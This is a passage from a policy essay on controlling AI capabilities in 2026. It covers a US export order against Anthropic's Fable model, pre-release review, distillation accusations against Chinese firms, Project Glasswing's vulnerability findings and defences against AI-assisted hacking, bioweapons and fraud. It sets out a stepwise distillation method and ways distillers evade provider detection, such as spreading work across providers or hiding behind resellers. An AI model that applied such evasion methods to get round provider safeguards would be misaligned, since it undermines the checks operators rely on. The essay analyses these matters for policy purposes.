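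But Lutnick named the two models in his letter without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help make. BIS had also excluded potential access, and an answer that nobody has asked for is only potential access. The argument would support an order to block particular kinds of output much better than it supports cutting off hundreds of millions of people.

Commerce could also argue that access gives away the technology bit by bit, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with much labor, and the rules do not treat this as a release of the source code. The government might still win in court. Cremean (2025), writing before the dispute in *AI Export Controls*, expects judges to uphold agencies' export decisions.

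Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says the company dropped the case once access returned. No court has therefore tested the government's legal theory, and BIS can use it again.

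A separate case gives some reason to worry about how officials might use this power. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In August a federal judge in California found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling did not concern the export order, and the administration may have sincerely feared the jailbreak, but that is very hard to check when the order comes in a private letter with no published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that worry it in a temporary control category, which would apply to every developer.

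### How rivals responded

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The shutdown is a partial counterexample, because one company's servers were enough of a chokepoint to stop all use within hours, but the government had much less control over what customers used instead.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that businesses in any country could download and run. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers abroad to use open-weight models so that nobody could cut them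 off.

Graylin and Rosenwasser call the three releases deliberate responses and expect lasting damage to trust in American AI. Because a model can't be built overnight, the order probably changed the advertising more than the products. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and developers who use such a service can switch models more easily than most companies. Still, foreign businesses now have a concrete reason to choose a slightly worse model they can keep over an excellent hosted one.

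Their point about staff is also partly right. They report that up to 70 percent of technical employees at the leading American companies were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most of those companies' engineers from their own companies' models. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule exempts. But the rule could well exclude the engineers most useful for fixing a jailbreak.

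### Review before release

Before Lutnick sent the letter, President Trump had signed an order on June 2 telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would also choose trusted partners to use the model early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next major test. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI said it had shown the model to the government and, at the government's request, would release it first to a small group. Steptoe put that group at about 20 organisations approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

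After the Anthropic order, the June procedure is only partly voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that developers have seen that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they don't follow the procedure. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The framework was due by August 1, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers can't know in advance what would make a model fail, and they have no obvious way to appeal.

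Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets technical standards and a transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this in an essay a few days before the letter came. The company was therefore objecting to the evidence and the procedure, and the kind of law it wants might still have delayed Fable.

China has the most formal system. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the public there. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. It can, but the Chinese assessment concentrates on forbidden political content, along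 with matters such as discrimination and privacy. Testing whether a chatbot repeats banned slogans is much quicker than testing whether it can break into a power company's network. The system also regulates services offered inside China, so it does little to protect someone abroad who downloads the weights.

The European Union lets developers release models without permission and relies instead on the duties that the AI Act places on developers of models over its compute threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers know their duties before launch, which is an improvement on a private letter, but a regulator that acts only after release may be too late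 to prevent the first misuse.

### Distillation

Filters and reviews mostly concern one dangerous answer at a time. Distillation gets its value from a very large number of harmless ones. A developer who wants to copy a skill from a stronger model, the teacher, into its own model, the student, goes through roughly these steps:

1. Write or collect many problems that need the skill, such as programming exercises.
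2. Send them to the teacher, usually through the API, and save the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for example by running each program to see whether it works.
4. Train the student to produce the answers that remain.
5. Test the student, find where it is weak and send the teacher more problems of that kind.

The fourth step is ordinary fine-tuning. For an answer of N tokens, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

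loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the question and all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss falls as the student finds the teacher's answer less surprising. Someone who had the teacher's weights could learn more from each answer, by copying the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it might have written. A customer usually sees only the one it chose, so distilling through an API takes more questions.

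It is still cheap. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1. If a company bought that many answers from Fable 5, at 5,000 tokens each and $50 per million tokens, it would pay

800,000 × 5,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $200,000

Training a student with 32 billion weights once on the result would take about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 530 hours on a single H100 chip. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold for the largest models. The student must already be a competent model, but anyone can download one.

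In DeepSeek's own comparison, one student of that size scored 73 percent on a hard American mathematics contest, while the same starting model scored 47 percent after a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher. However, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little ability on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

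### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and a busy programmer could easily have that many. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

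*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. They are right that it is common, since most large developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and people who open thousands of accounts under false names presumably know about these restrictions. DeepSeek gave a narrower answer when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1 in 2025, saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models but acknowledging that the web pages used in pretraining contained text written by AI.

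It is much harder to establish how far distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which seems more likely. Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models suggests that about half of their recent progress came from better pretraining, where a teacher's answers probably help less than in later training. Chinese companies have also published improvements of their own, which other developers have used.

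Some indirect evidence suggests that copying matters. A student model learns mainly what was covered by the questions used to train it, so distilled models should do relatively badly on unusual tests. The longer lag that Epoch AI found on its furniture test fits this. But a developer that tuned its models to popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern without distilling anything. To settle the question, someone would need the companies' training data.

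Providers have several ways to make distillation harder:

- They can hide the model's full reasoning and show customers a summary, which gives a student less to copy. OpenAI has done this since o1. Customers then have less to go on when they check an answer.
- They can demand proof of identity and limit how much a new account may use. This raises the price of 24,000 false accounts, but a reseller with real customers can mix a distiller's questions in with theirs.
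- They can look for accounts that send similar questions, pay in the same way or work in shifts. One company sees only its own traffic, so a distiller can divide the work among several teachers unless the providers compare notes.
- They can watermark answers by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software can detect. A student may pick up traces of the pattern, which would help to prove what happened but wouldn't prevent it.

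Anthropic's classifiers also send suspected distillers to Opus 4.8, so that they train on the older model's outputs. This is probably better than refusing, because a distiller who is refused knows at once to try another account. Anthropic loses some of that advantage by notifying users of the switch, as it does for everyone else. But switching them secretly would mislead honest customers whom the classifiers flag by mistake, such as a business producing test questions for its own software.

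## When the capability spreads anyway: controls on harmful use and stronger defences

A provider that catches someone distilling its model can close the account, but the distilled model keeps the capabilities it gained, and its developer may publish the weights. Controls on chips, weights and access therefore mostly delay the spread of capabilities. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether governments should concentrate on extending that delay or on preparing for when it ends.

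### Nonproliferation and resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to uranium and propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers. AI companies would guard their models' weights, and they would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, as DNA suppliers do with dangerous orders. The three treat rivalry between the major powers as a separate problem, to be managed through the threat of sabotage.

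They think all nations have an interest in keeping such AI from terrorists. That is plausible, but the major suppliers would still have to cooperate. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of a long-running US-Chinese dialogue discuss whether those suppliers could do so.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the premises behind nonproliferation, including that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She objects that permanently denying people a capability gets harder as costs fall. A government can watch the few companies with the most advanced models, but to keep one fixed capability from everyone, it would have to watch more people every year. She imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and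 less uranium, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to investigate landowners, and they would still miss some.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also put defence first. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes resilience the main answer to catastrophic risks, and their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defends the idea. They define resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

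They also dislike rules that burden toolmakers for what other people might do. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a Senate bill would initially have made it a crime to put bomb-making information online. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. A law like this controls harmful use and leaves the technique public, but it can't deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught or doesn't care.

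Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, anyone can download one, and defenders have gained a great deal from them. The example is fair for finding flaws, but turning a fuzzer's crash report into a working attack still took human skill, and the newest AI models can often do that too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change may be rough, and recall that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites in the early years of the web.

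The two sides partly agree. Toner supports limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Both sides want better screening of DNA orders. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan differ from Hendrycks and colleagues mainly over whether denying access can work for long enough to be the main defence.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by encouraging companies to keep new models on their own servers, or by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives and starting work sooner. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices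 make known pathogens. OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described the work to be done in this time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent, so adaptation assumes that people have the capability. The paper divides measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. The table applies this scheme to three kinds of misuse.

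| Misuse | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Prosecute intruders | Fix flaws and require a second proof of identity at login | Restore systems from backups |
| Engineered pathogen | Screen DNA orders and vet laboratory staff | Detect outbreaks early and supply masks and vaccines | Treat patients and keep essential services running |
| Fraud | Close accounts that receive stolen money | Delay unusual payments | Reimburse victims |

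Toner warns that a buffer could also end early if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest test of the buffer so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. About 50 partners, including large software companies, used it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier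 with an older Claude model.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing who found the flaw. But Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows what had happened by November 2 to the flaws found in that software.

| Stage | Number |
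|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, though some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly flaws are reported, and that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it and the outside firms lack the capacity to report them.

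Critics have been harsher. After the May report, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not examine. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes by November, 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's figure is the better measure, and VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, but 629 fixes is still a small number for seven months.

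The main reason seems to be a shortage of people. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a weaker Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, because they could assign paid staff rather than persuade volunteers.

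Weak reports also use up maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one Anthropic service as not being vulnerabilities. They rated six as low in severity and had yet to decide on the other nine. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the same problem from the perspective of someone who packages software for Gentoo Linux. Even an honest report takes expertise to judge, since the danger often depends on how people use the program.

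VulnCheck also points out that only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since attackers exploit only a small share of all published flaws and some of these were fixed before anyone outside knew of them. The rise in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600 two months later, is more worrying. Claude may have found some of the same flaws more than once, but VulnCheck suspects that other people are finding them while the reports wait, which would mean that attackers can find them too.

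Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by an estimated six or seven months. On that estimate, the buffer that opened with Mythos Preview would have been closing in October or early November, when seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws still had no fix. The buffer may be longer if Mythos was an unusually large advance. Anthropic has recognised that fixing flaws is the bottleneck, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

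### From a fix to a protected computer

A software fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Maintainers first add the fix to the main copy of the code. They then have to add it to the versions people run, and they sometimes fail to do so. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions "backport gaps" and discusses them in Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. After that, each organisation has to test the new version and install it on every affected machine.

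Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new code, and AI makes this much faster. Software projects have traditionally kept a flaw secret until the fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now works less well because AI agents can turn small public clues into a working attack.

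The PHP2Shell flaws showed how little time defenders can have. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model exposed them in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes two critical flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. Organisations around the world began hurrying to install fixes on October 21, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to October 17, so even defenders who acted on the first day were late. Attempts multiplied soon after the fixes came out. The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared, since *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) found little sign of successful large-scale attacks.

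Many sites could not install an official fix because, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, there is none for PHP 8.1 and older versions. Their owners have to move to a newer version of PHP, which may break a site that nobody has maintained for years.

Hurried fixes can also cause failures. On November 17 an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information failed during maintenance. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP fixes, after which some systems did "not come back up". The evidence doesn't connect this failure to the serious ones at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration that month, though many people suspected a link. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network change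 it began introducing in the summer, and neither the government nor the companies found a common cause or an attack. The NSA failure is the only one of these that an official has tied to the PHP fixes.

Former security officials say in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime. A hospital that installs every fix immediately may crash its own records system, but testing each fix for a month gives attackers that long to exploit the flaw. Attackers need only one machine that still has the flaw, and they don't care if a failed attempt crashes it.

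Defenders have a large advantage in software because a fix is as easy to copy as an attack. If a maintainer repairs a widely used encryption library, every program that uses it can benefit. Good default settings, a second proof of identity at login and reliable backups also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Well-funded defenders could therefore plausibly come out ahead of attackers in software, although old equipment that its maker no longer supports will remain vulnerable for years.

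### Biology: what still stands in the way

Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot must still obtain a pathogen or the DNA to build one, get suitable equipment, keep living material viable, produce enough of it and find a way to spread it. Each step takes materials or tacit knowledge. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a vaccine strain that doesn't cause the disease, and nobody is known to have been harmed.

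In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 of them to work on tasks of the kind needed to build a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The models tested are also now well over a year old, so the trial is stronger evidence that laboratory skill matters than it is evidence that today's models can't help.

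Governments can intervene at the physical steps whatever happens to AI. Screening DNA orders is the most developed example. Edward You represented the FBI when officials drew up the 2010 guidance on those orders. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the officials were much better at identifying dangerous sequences than at judging customers' intentions. He would now include people who understand logistics and relations between suppliers and customers. They could help spot a buyer whose purchases make no sense together, even if each order looks harmless.

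If prevention fails, early detection is very valuable because infections grow exponentially. If they double every four days, a monitoring system that raises the alarm 12 days sooner does so with only an eighth as many people infected. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. They need funding to do this continuously, including in years when they find nothing.

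Vaccines are much slower than software fixes. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year, and the first authorisations came that December. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. But 100 days at the same rate of growth is 25 doublings:

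2^25 ≈ 33.6 million

A real outbreak would slow down well before one case became 33 million, because people would change their behaviour or become immune. The arithmetic still shows that even a very fast vaccine is useful mainly if something else limits the spread in the meantime.

A good respirator filters particles whatever pathogen they carry, so an attacker can't defeat it by redesigning a protein, as might be possible with a vaccine or a screening tool. Air filters in hospitals and public buildings work in the same general way. But governments have to buy respirators before an outbreak, because hospitals can run short once one begins, as they did in 2020. Respirators and air filters help much less against diseases that don't spread through the air.

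*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), adds attribution, the ability to trace an attack to its source. A government that expects others to trace an attack has a reason not to launch one. Attribution is less likely to restrain a small group that wants publicity.

Defence is generally slower and more expensive in biology than in software. The release of one pathogen could force governments to protect millions of people, and vaccines, unlike software patches, can't be sent over the internet. Barriers to carrying out an attack therefore matter more in biology, and so does any delay in the spread of AI that would lower them.

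### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud that uses AI requires no DNA, laboratory or large computer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of his colleagues. Models small enough to run on a personal computer can now write personalised messages or imitate a voice, so limits on advanced chips do almost nothing to stop this kind of fraud.

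Even when a capability has spread, a thief who uses it still has to move the money, which gives banks a chance to intervene. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that governing AI will come to look more like preventing fraud than like nuclear nonproliferation. Defensive systems like those described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

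The law can give banks a reason to pay for such checks. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving companies splitting the cost. A rule like this applies whether or not the criminal used AI, so it will not go out of date when the models change.

Persuasion is harder to control because there is no payment to stop, but officials can sometimes act against the means of delivery. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, and a phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The case against them rested on false caller information, which is much easier to prohibit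 than a persuasive message.

A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate breaks no rule of this kind, however persuasive it is. In the United States a law against persuasive arguments would very probably be unconstitutional, and in most countries it would invite censorship. Governments can require political advertisers to identify themselves, and platforms can remove networks of fake accounts, but neither measure applies to a private conversation on someone's own computer. Remedies are also weak, because nobody can easily undo a change of opinion or rerun an election, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim.

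### Paying for preparation

Kapoor and Narayanan convincingly explain why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies. In 2026, they could cite little federal action on AI-driven hacking beyond a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

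Some spending decisions have weakened defences. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had designed so quickly. It said these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Even if that was right, the country needed another way to respond quickly to a new pathogen, and slower vaccine methods are a poor substitute.

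Open-source software has a similar problem on a smaller scale. AI companies can pay to search thousands of projects for flaws, but volunteers do most of the fixing. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes an industry effort to secure this software, and Anthropic has partnered with a fund that helps maintainers handle reports. It seems fair to expect the companies that profit from these models, and those that build products on free code, to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

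Without such funding, delay achieves much less. Suppose that hospitals need two years to replace their weakest systems, and that a new hacking capability becomes widely available seven months after it first appears. If the hospitals start work when it first appears, they are vulnerable for 17 months. A control that delayed the spread by another 16 months would cut that to one month, which is a strong argument for having both the control and the repairs. But if the hospitals get no funding to start until the attacks begin, they are vulnerable for the full two years with or without the control.
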